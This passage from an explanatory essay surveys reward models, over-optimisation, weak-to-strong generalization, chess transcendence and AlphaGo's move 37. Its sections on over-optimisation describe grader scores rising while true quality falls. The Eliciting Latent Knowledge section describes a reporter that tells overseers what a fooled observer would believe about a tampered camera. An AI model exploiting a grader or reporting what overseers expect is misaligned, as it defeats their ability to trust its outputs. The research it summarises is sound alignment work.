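The reward models also remained more accurate than older measures on these improved summaries. ROUGE, which counts words shared with a human summary, agreed with the labellers on about 57 percent of pairs written by the imitating models. On pairs written by the comparison-trained models, its agreement fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed with the labellers on 62 percent. However, the reward models favoured longer summaries. When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, people preferred the edited version 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time.

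Reward models trained on comparisons are now a routine part of developing language models. In robotics, *Robometer* extended the approach to more than a million attempts by people and 21 kinds of robot. It can learn from an ungraded failed attempt by pairing it with a successful one. On average, it ranked attempts 14 percent better than the leading earlier graders.

Robometer would nevertheless be poorly suited to recognising an attempt better than an expert's. Its progress score runs from 0 to 1, and every expert demonstration ends at 1. Its training pairs compare experts only with worse attempts at the task. The designers also gave every video the same number of frames so that the grader couldn't use length as a sign of quality, which removes most of the evidence that one robot worked faster than another. These choices make sense for telling success from failure, but they would hide the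 robotic equivalent of the fast program.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

A grader that ranks ordinary work well can fail when another program searches for work that the grader scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with an early version of their reward model. Light training against it improved the summaries, but with heavier training, readers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. This is called over-optimisation, pursuing a grader's score so hard that the score keeps rising while the target quality falls.

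Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots to look for the causes in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. The grader learned from more than 52,000 comparisons, which the researchers labelled using the true scoring rule, and it picked the better of two new attempts 97.6 percent of the time. Yet the robot trained with this grader succeeded in only 60 percent of trials, while one trained with the true rule succeeded in 99 percent.

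In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction was almost always an improvement. The grader learned to reward the direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and it gave its highest scores to a spoon behind the person's head. Its accuracy on new attempts did not show the error, because the spoon came from the front in those too. The labels did not cause the problem, and neither did the robot's training, since the grader scored the bad behaviour above the correct one.

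Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the problem grows. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true quality and trained smaller reward models on its choices.

The simplest way to pursue a grader's score is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers measured how far this moves the output away from the model's ordinary answers with the formula

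d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

using natural logarithms. The true quality of the chosen answers, compared with ordinary ones, then followed the curve

quality = d × (α − βd)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the grader's errors overtake it. Quality peaks when d equals α/(2β). The next table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Answers to choose from | d | True quality of the chosen answer |
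|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With this grader, choosing from 43 answers works best, and choosing from 60,000 loses most of the gain. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β, so they could be used to choose from more answers before quality fell. The researchers chose the formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

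A similar curve, with log d in place of the second d, fitted reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of selecting among its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve also fits methods that train a model directly on comparisons, so overoptimization evidently occurs even without a separate reward model.

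Regression toward the mean cannot by itself explain the fall in quality, because it narrows the gaps between answers without changing their order. Quality can fall only if higher scores stop corresponding to higher quality outside the training examples. Gao and colleagues describe a grader trained only on examples where longer answers did better, which keeps rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

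One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the small grader scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top choice was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored much higher than the sponge and the large grader scored much lower. Out of 30,000, its top choice was about a pothole, and the large grader also scored that above the sponge, so the large grader's "true" scores were debatable too. The curves show how a small grader's scores diverge from a large one's, but not the mistakes that human judges would have made.

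### Why errors among the best answers do most harm

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in grading the best answers. Suppose a model uses best-of-n selection, writing 50 answers and keeping the one the grader ranks highest. With a perfect grader, the chosen answer is on average better than 98 percent of the model's ordinary answers. The table shows what happens if the grader ranks some of the answers in reverse order.

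| Answers in reverse order | Pairs ranked correctly | Share of ordinary answers that the chosen one beats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| All but the best tenth | 19% | 98% |
| The best tenth | 99% | 92% |
| The best half | 75% | 52% |

A grader's overall accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how well it works for selecting the best work. A grader that ranks only the best tenth correctly gets most pairs wrong, but its selections are almost as good as a perfect grader's. They are better than those of a grader that ranks 99 percent of pairs correctly and is wrong only about the best tenth. If a grader puts the best half in reverse order, selecting by its rankings achieves almost nothing.

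Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning, where training favours high-scoring answers exponentially. Their proof assumes that an answer's score depends only on its true quality. Real graders can give a terrible answer a top score because of an irrelevant feature, as happened with the spoon behind the head. The grader must therefore rank excellent answers correctly and also keep bad answers from scoring above them.

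The team tested the idea with rubrics, because written criteria can leave out irrelevant features of style. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question, then revised it to separate pairs of good answers. In one medical example, two answers tied at 18 out of 20 on the original rubric. They scored 25 and 22 out of 27 on the revised rubric, whose criteria included whether the answer called for an urgent scan.

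On medical questions, a small model trained with the original rubrics beat a stronger version of itself 21.7 percent of the time. Revising each rubric with one pair of answers raised this win rate to 22.4 percent when the answers came from a weaker Gemini model and to 26.5 percent when they came from a stronger one. Four pairs from a varied group of leading models raised it to 34.4 percent. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers were better, so the better evidence comes from HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by experts, where the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

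Excellent examples helped less when graders were trained on comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pairs from the stronger Gemini model led to a win rate of 22.4 percent, while one trained on pairs from the small model led to 26.8 percent. Using both kinds of pair raised the win rate to 30.7 percent but left the HealthBench score unchanged. The team suspects that the reward model had learned superficial features of the better answers. They had only a few thousand pairs of each kind, and note that others have succeeded with up to 20 million examples.

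Even the improved rubrics often failed to pick the better of two good answers. Revising them with four pairs from the stronger Gemini model raised their accuracy on such comparisons from 40.3 to 49.2 percent, counting ties as errors, compared with 68.9 percent on pairs of weaker answers. The method also needs answers better than the trained model's own, which are unavailable when the work to be graded is better than any existing example.

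### When a ranking extends past its examples

A learned ranking can correctly judge work better than any of its examples if quality keeps depending on the same features in the same way. This was roughly true in Breakout and Enduro, where better play means breaking more bricks or overtaking more cars, and the better examples already did more of this than the worse ones. It was less true in the maze games, where a player has to balance several goals.

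The grader must also have learned the features that matter rather than others that happened to accompany them. This requires comparisons in which the two kinds of feature vary separately, such as approaches to the mouth from both sides, or programs with and without the safety check. People can also help by removing irrelevant features. When Tien and colleagues did this for a robot arm that had to reach a target, performance improved almost steadily with each feature they removed.

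The way a grader calculates its score affects which kinds of unfamiliar work it grades well, even when the training comparisons are the same. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model on identical data with the same Bradley–Terry loss. One calculates its score from the language model's internal representation of an answer, and the other from the probability the model assigns to the answer's words. The second kind relied more on surface wording and usually did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. On new subjects, such as mathematics and code, it did as well as the first kind or better.

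The most dependable remedy is to collect new comparisons as the work improves, so that the grader never has to extrapolate far. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final quality, so four rounds add twice as much as two. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which is plausible only while the judges can still tell which of two new pieces of work is better.

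## Whether a grader can judge better than the people who taught it

People often misjudge which of two pieces of work is better. A grader trained on their judgments can avoid the mistakes that vary from judge to judge, but it tends to learn the ones that the judges share.

### Mistakes that average out

Suppose that three judges each pick the better of two essays 80 percent of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

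0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time, which is better than any of its members.

A grader can get the same benefit from one verdict per pair. Suppose it learns from thousands of pairs, many of them similar in the features that matter, and for each type of pair about four labels in five favour the better essay. The grader estimates an 80 percent chance that the better essay is preferred, and if it always picks the essay more likely to be preferred, it is right almost every time. It can beat a single judge who supplied all the labels, as long as that judge's mistakes are random. But it has to generalise across similar pairs, because memorising every label would reproduce the judge's mistakes.

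A shared error is a mistake that most judges make in the same direction. Suppose the better essay is unconventional in one pair out of ten, and every judge prefers the other essay in those pairs. On the remaining pairs, each judge is independently right eight times out of nine, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 80 percent.

| Judges voting | All mistakes independent | One pair in ten misjudged by everyone |
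|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 90% |

With the shared error, adding judges cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90 percent. Averaging marks doesn't remove a shared error either. If all markers are half a mark too harsh on a certain type of essay, and each also makes a random error of about one mark, the typical error is 1.12 marks for one marker, 0.71 for the average of four and 0.51 for the average of a hundred.

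Voting can even make judgments less accurate. If each of 11 judges independently recognises the merit of an unconventional essay 40 percent of the time, the majority recognises it only about 25 percent of the time. A grader that learned to predict the majority would be worse at judging such essays than any one of the judges who taught it.

### Chess programs that outplay their examples

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a chess model trained to imitate people can play better than any of them. They call this "transcendence". Their data came from about a billion games on the website Lichess, where players' ratings rise as they win. They trained three small models, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, the players'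 ratings or a view of the board.

A setting called temperature determines how such a model chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move, including blunders, with the probability it assigns to a human playing it. Near 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of its sources, because its average result is the average of theirs. At a temperature near 0, the model in effect takes a vote among the players it learned from.

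At the lowest temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. For the 1000-rated model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder at critical moments, each in a different way.

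The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Stronger players' moves in common positions were indeed less varied, as would happen if their remaining mistakes were mostly shared. But a small model that isn't shown the board might not get far beyond 1500 whatever examples it is trained on, so the study doesn't establish the cause. The researchers also point out that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

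In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later distinguished three ways a model can surpass its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts incomplete and partly false knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

A model trained on 100 experts who made independent errors, and who each had only 20 percent of the facts right, answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The correct answer usually won the vote among the experts because their wrong answers were spread over many possibilities. Voting would fail for a grader choosing between two verdicts, because judges who are right 20 percent of the time would mostly choose the same wrong one.

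Non-experts often share misconceptions, so the researchers also tested experts with different specialities. Even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, a model could become almost perfectly accurate if it learned from enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew. People with a misconception about a subject rarely wrote about it, so they no longer outvoted the experts who knew it well.

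The third way is to combine facts that no single expert has all of. One expert might know where a person works, and another where that employer is based. The model answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule, and more than 60 percent when it could write out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. That is closer to what a grader faces when work is good in a way no judge has encountered.

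### Strong models trained by weak ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studies how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems were available, so the researchers had a small language model stand in for the people and teach a much more capable one.

They first trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and a much larger model, the student, trained on those labels. For comparison, a copy of the large model trained on the correct labels to show what it could achieve with perfect teaching. The researchers called this the ceiling, and measured success by the share of the gap that the student closed:

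performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80, the student has recovered half the gap. EleutherAI, a research group that later used the same measure, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, scores zero.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, students almost always did better than their supervisors. A student from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was comparable to GPT-2. With the smallest supervisor, the largest student recovered about 25 percent of the gap, but this rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles,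 students recovered more than 40 percent of the gap when the supervisor was slightly weaker, and almost nothing when it was far weaker.

The worst results were on reward modelling, the task most like the one a learned grader faces. The student had to predict which of several chatbot answers people preferred, and it usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. Letting it first read the answers without any preferences added 10 to 20 percentage points. The correct labels in this task were themselves human preferences, so even a perfect score would not have shown better judgement than people's.

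The experiment still showed that a student can learn from a teacher without copying all of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

### Which mistakes a stronger grader copies

To find out why, Burns and colleagues made artificial labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. Students became much more accurate than the labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on the supervisor when they could easily reproduce its errors. In another test, only the longest questions had wrong labels, and students learned this pattern quickly.

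The correct mark for each of the five programs is 7 minus one-twentieth of its running time. Suppose a grader that can only fit straight lines learns from an assistant instead of the instructor. The table compares an assistant who makes erratic errors with one who consistently undervalues speed.

| Program | Correct mark | Erratic assistant | Assistant who undervalues speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 seconds) | 2 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
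| B (80 seconds) | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| C (60 seconds) | 4 | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| D (50 seconds) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| E (40 seconds) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The straight line that best fits the erratic assistant's marks is exactly the correct one, so the grader marks all five programs correctly, though the assistant got three wrong. It also gives the 10-second program the correct 6.5. The other assistant's marks all lie on an incorrect straight line, 6 minus one-fortieth of the running time, so a grader fitted to them repeats every error and gives the 10-second program 5.75.

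Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theory. The student's gain depends on its misfit, meaning how far it remains from its supervisor's labels after training. In the simplest case, with squared errors,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

This holds if the grader can express the correct rule and any mixture of two rules it can express. The erratic assistant's squared errors add up to 0.375, and the grader's misfit is also 0.375, so the grader's own error is zero. With the other assistant, the misfit is zero, so the grader is no more accurate than the assistant. Misfit therefore helps when the grader cannot reproduce its teacher's errors, which depends on the grader as well as on the errors. A more flexible grader could match the erratic assistant's marks exactly, and would then be no more accurate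 than that assistant.

Yet larger students often do better in practice, and later theory offers some reasons. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), improvement is more likely when the student approximates the average of what its teacher might have said, which removes the teacher's chance variations. The paper shows that using a larger student can help with this. For a simple type of model, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that the student filters out random variation in patterns it hasn't learned, but inherits its teacher's error one for one in those it has. The teacher's blind spots also limit the student. For instance, if an assistant never looks at the safety check, that assistant's marks can't teach a grader to value it.

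*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that earlier theories give the student: greater capacity, stronger restrictions on what it can fit, and early stopping. Early stopping works because the student often learns the correct pattern before it learns its teacher's mistakes. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that with plentiful data a student corrects labels early in training and may get worse if training continues. In the reward-modelling experiment, students far stronger than their supervisors began to get worse before they had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment added about 5 percentage points to the recovered share, but the researchers needed the correct labels to identify that moment.

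Most of these results concern new work that resembles the training examples. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers a teacher that relies on a misleading cue, as an essay grader might rely on long words. With enough labels, the student is guaranteed to improve on this teacher if exceptions to the cue are as common in the student's data as in the teacher's. The guarantee no longer holds if they are more or less common, which may well be the case when an essay grader moves from human writing to AI writing, as e-rater did in the GRE study.

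Other researchers try to remove bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students with weak teachers usually still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and warns that confidently wrong labels can make learning fail completely when the new data differ from the old. It proposes learning when to trust the teacher. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the more dependable labels to train a grader that checks each step of an answer in biology. Selection works well against erratic labels, but shared errors are harder to remove because the labels that contain them agree with each other and therefore look dependable.

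### Why fitting the labels is not enough

Some philosophers and AI researchers have a more general reason to doubt that a grader can learn from people to judge better than they do. Applied to grading, their argument has four premises:

1. The labels record what the judges said about the work.
2. The rule "what these judges would call good" fits the labels at least as well as the rule "what is good".
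3. The two rules give different verdicts wherever the judges would be mistaken.
4. Judges are especially likely to be mistaken about work better than, or different from, anything they have seen.

If all four are true, a grader's good fit to the labels is no reason to expect it to judge out-of-range work correctly. More labels of the same kind don't help, because both rules predict the same labels.

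*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show how two rules can agree in training and differ later. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A second program, the reporter, uses the system's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. The reporter could learn to be a "direct translator", which puts the system's information into human terms, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both would answer every training question correctly. But if a thief took the diamond and tampered with the camera so that the diamond still appeared on screen, the translator would report that it was gone and the simulator would report that it was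 safe.

If the people never make a mistake in training, both reporters fit the training data equally well. If they do make mistakes, the simulator fits better because it predicts the mistakes too. Similarly, if the judges who train a grader all undervalue unconventional essays, the grader will fit their scores better by undervaluing those essays too.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about inferring people's goals from their behaviour. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a person's goals and how the person turns goals into actions, and show that any set of goals can explain any behaviour under a suitable assumption about how the person acts. For example, an instructor who gives faster programs higher marks may value speed and mark accordingly, but the instructor could also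 value slowness and always mark against their own values, or value nothing and mark by habit. The result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that preferring the simplest doesn't help. Reversing both the goals and the way of acting on them barely lengthens the program. An explanation in which people always get exactly what they want is also very short. A realistic one has to describe many human biases, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it must be longer, and support this with examples from psychology. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how rational they are, which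 can't come from observation alone.

Some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as that instructors usually try to reward good work. That rules out an instructor who secretly values slowness, but not the theory that the instructor is never wrong. A grader that treats labels as correct by definition has in effect adopted that theory. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of this approach. The researchers adjust an automated judge of AI-written news answers until it agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, or until it stops improving. If the experts still can't agree on an item, a majority vote decides. This makes the judge faithful to the experts, so its standard includes any error that most of them share.

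### Whether simpler rules favour the truth

One objection is that a grader may learn the correct rule because it is simpler. "Faster programs are better" is shorter than "faster programs are better, except that this instructor distrusts unfamiliar designs". A learner that prefers short rules should pick the correct one when both fit the training examples equally well.

However, the advantage disappears as mistakes accumulate. Suppose that the instructor's prejudice takes an extra 100 bits to describe, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no answer. Both rules allow for a 10 percent chance that any label is wrong. Each time the prejudice produces a wrong label, the longer rule predicts it and the shorter one doesn't, which is worth

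log₂(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 3.2 bits

to the longer rule. After 32 such labels, the longer rule has made up for its length, and a learner that weighs simplicity against fit should switch to it. This may help to explain why students sometimes do better early in training, before they have seen enough of their teacher's mistakes to learn them.

The truth may also not be simpler to report. In the vault, a direct translator has to convert the system's whole understanding of events into human concepts, while a human simulator needs only the video and a model of how people interpret it. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of favouring the translator, such as penalising answers that are inconsistent across similar cases, and found a possible way for a bad reporter to get around each one. *ELK prize results*, also from the Alignment Research Center, examined the idea of rewarding reporters whose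 answers are harder to predict. A simulator could pass this test by picking at random among the events consistent with the video.

These counterexamples show only that the methods might fail. The researchers are looking for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can conceive of a single failure. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer mistakes, which suggests that real training often favours the truth to some extent.

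### Knowledge from before training

Before a language model learns to grade, it is trained on an enormous amount of text. It may have learned a good deal about sound arguments from that text, in which case the judges' labels only have to indicate which part of its knowledge to use. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* proves that weak feedback can bring out hidden knowledge in this way. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a strong model may need far fewer examples than its weak teacher did, because it only has to search among features it already has. But the teacher's errors still limit how accurately its labels can identify the right feature.

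The best experimental support comes from image recognition. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy, to teach a model that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The student reached 64.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent when it learned from correct labels. Its earlier training included no human labels from which it could have learned the right classifications, so its own understanding of images must have helped it correct AlexNet's mistakes.

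But language models have also been trained on many reviews, examiners' reports and marked essays. They have learned what people say about work as well as something about its quality, and training on human labels could draw on either kind of knowledge. Burns and colleagues see this as a serious difference between their experiment and the problem they hope to solve. Their student models weren't specially trained to predict small models' mistakes, while future models will probably be very good at predicting human ones. They also warn that the models' training data may have included many of the test tasks, or similar ones. Grading work beyond anything people have done might require knowledge that nobody has written down.

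### Judges of unequal skill

The argument speaks of "these judges" as if they shared one opinion, but real judges disagree, and their disagreements reveal something about who is right. Suppose three judges, Ada, Ben and Cara, each say yes or no to many essays, and their mistakes are independent. Ada and Ben agree on 74 percent of the essays, Ada and Cara on 58 percent, and Ben and Cara on 56 percent. If *a* and *b* are two judges' chances of being right, then

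2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

The three rates give 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve Ada and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so Ada is right 90 percent of the time. The same method gives 80 percent for Ben and 60 percent for Cara. A grader can then trust Ada more without being given any correct answers. *DC-W2S* traces this tradition of reconciling conflicting labels to Dawid and Skene (1979).

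A grader can do better than the average judge this way, and the argument is weaker when the grader knows who gave each label. But the equation has a second solution, in which Ada is right 10 percent of the time, Ben 20 percent and Cara 40 percent. Choosing the first solution means assuming that judges are better than chance, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't come from observation.

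The method also relies on the graders making independent mistakes. If Ben and Cara both learned at the same school to distrust unconventional essays, they will agree more often, and the calculation will overestimate their skill. If only Ada appreciates such essays, her correct verdicts will lower her estimated skill. As in the experiment with fictional experts, her knowledge can prevail if she marks most of the unconventional essays, but then someone has to know which essays to give her.

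### When people can recognise what they could not produce

Judges are likely to be wrong about work beyond the range of human exemplars on some tasks, but not on others. People can often recognise good work they could not have done themselves. Readers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study preferred the model's summaries to those available for imitation, and anyone with a stopwatch can tell that a program that runs in 10 seconds is faster than any they could write. In such cases, a grader that correctly predicts the judges' verdict also gives the right one.

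Expertise is less dependable where there has been no chance to practise. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts' intuition deserves trust when their field has regular patterns and they have learned these through long practice with feedback. An examiner who has marked thousands of ordinary essays meets both conditions when marking another one. The examiner has had no such practice with an essay unlike any of these, but may feel just as confident judging it.

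### Correcting labels with later outcomes

A more direct way around the argument is to stop relying only on judges. Yang and colleagues describe training signals that come from events, such as whether a program runs, a proof passes a checker or a player wins a game. They warn that graders are more exposed to correlated errors when their feedback depends less on such independent evidence.

Outcomes can also show that a simple rule is better than the experts. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which simple mechanical rules often predicted better than clinicians using unstructured judgement. Researchers could tell because they knew what later happened to the patients.

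Even a partial set of outcomes can change which rule a grader learns. In the example of the prejudiced instructor, each wrong label favored the rule that included the prejudice by 3.2 bits. If an outcome later corrects that label, it counts against the rule by the same amount. Once outcomes have corrected half of the mistakes, the gains and losses cancel out, and the grader learns the correct rule because it is shorter.

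However, it matters which labels are corrected. If outcomes are available only for programs a company decided to use, a grader could learn to predict outcomes for that type of program and the instructor's opinion for all others. Checking a random sample of programs would prevent this, though it would mean running some that the instructor considers bad.

Outcomes can mislead too. In the vault, the recording shows the diamond safely in place, but the thief has tampered with it. The shortcut program without the safety check would have an excellent record until the first time the data were corrupted. If corruption occurs once in a thousand runs, a trial of 100 runs has about a 90 percent chance of showing no problem.

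## Recognising a kind of quality the examples never showed

Suppose a sixth program takes 60 seconds and keeps the safety check, but can also resume its work after a power cut, which none of the five exemplars could do. A grader fitted to running times gives it a 4, the same as program C. To credit the new feature, the grader would need a way to detect it and a basis for valuing it, and the instructor's marks provide neither. The best-known example of a program with both comes from the board game Go.

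### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where Go tradition strongly discourages playing so early. Professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*. A textbook from Manning recounts that the commentator Michael Redmond took the stone off his demonstration board and looked around as if to confirm it. Redmond said the next day that he still didn't really understand the move. Lee took 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose the game and the match.

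AlphaGo chose its moves with the help of two neural networks that had learned from different things. Google DeepMind explains that the policy network selects moves and the value network predicts the winner. The policy network began by learning what people play from thousands of games between human experts. The program then played against versions of itself, and the value network learned from the results of those games.

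The policy network gave move 37 a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000. A grader that rewarded likeness to human play would have marked it close to zero. But AlphaGo used the probability only to decide which moves to examine first. As it searched, it added a bonus to its current evaluation of each move:

bonus = p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves. (The full formula also multiplies every bonus by the same constant.) Suppose two moves look equally good after 10,000 tries. One has a probability of 0.5 and has had 5,000 of the tries, so its bonus is 0.5 × 100 / 5,001, or about 0.01. The other has a probability of 0.0001 and has had none, so its bonus is 0.0001 × 100, which is also 0.01. At about this point, the search tries the unlikely move for the first time.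 The move's bonus then halves, and the search tries it many more times only if the positions it leads to look promising.

Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the move must have had a very high evaluation to overcome such a low probability. That evaluation combined the value network's output with the results of quick simulated games played to the end. AlphaGo could rate a move highly even when its human examples made the move look unlikely, because it separately judged whether the move would help it win. It also evaluated the whole board, so nobody had to list beforehand which features might matter.

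Human play still influenced both networks, since the self-play started from a program that had learned from people. DeepMind removed this influence in a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and trained without human games. It won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

Winning one game is weak evidence that a particular move was good, and AlphaGo's evaluations could be wrong. AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game, but Lee's move 78 confused it and Lee won. Many professionals called the move "divine". Three months later, Aja Huang of DeepMind said that a repaired version of AlphaGo would answer it properly and keep its lead. If he was right, the professionals had admired a move that worked because AlphaGo replied badly. Both AlphaGo and the experts could misjudge something new, but AlphaGo's developers could use further games to find its mistakes.

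### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may be able to learn to recognise such novelties. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this in chess. AlphaZero learned the game without human examples and plays far better than any person.

The researchers compared continuations AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the two. They called each pattern a concept. A useful concept had to be teachable, so they tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves could learn it from examples. This test ruled out 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because positions from human games could represent those concepts as well as positions from AlphaZero's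 games could.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on some of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
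| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the group was tiny and the lessons may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. No comparison group took the second test without the lessons. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with a much stronger player, which is good evidence of quality but not a direct measure of it.

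In one puzzle, AlphaZero used two old ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but how it combined them and where it used them were new. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour drew the pawn forward and weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

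*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero's network contains many familiar human concepts, though it never saw a human game. This may be why the players could follow its plans at all. A quality with no familiar parts might be much harder to teach.

Understanding a new idea did not always lead the players to choose it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier account of the experiment, that after the lessons the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. A grader trained only on their choices would learn that those moves were inferior, while one also trained on the comments might at least learn that they deserved consideration.

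### Criteria that emerge from the work

Teachers meet the same difficulty when they mark essays, designs and other work with no single right answer. Sadler argues that experienced markers form an impression of the whole work while noticing particular features, and only afterwards score it on the listed criteria. Sometimes the impression and the scores disagree, as when a work that seems brilliant does not excel on every criterion. Some markers then adjust the separate scores until the total matches their impression, which hides the real reason for the grade from the student.

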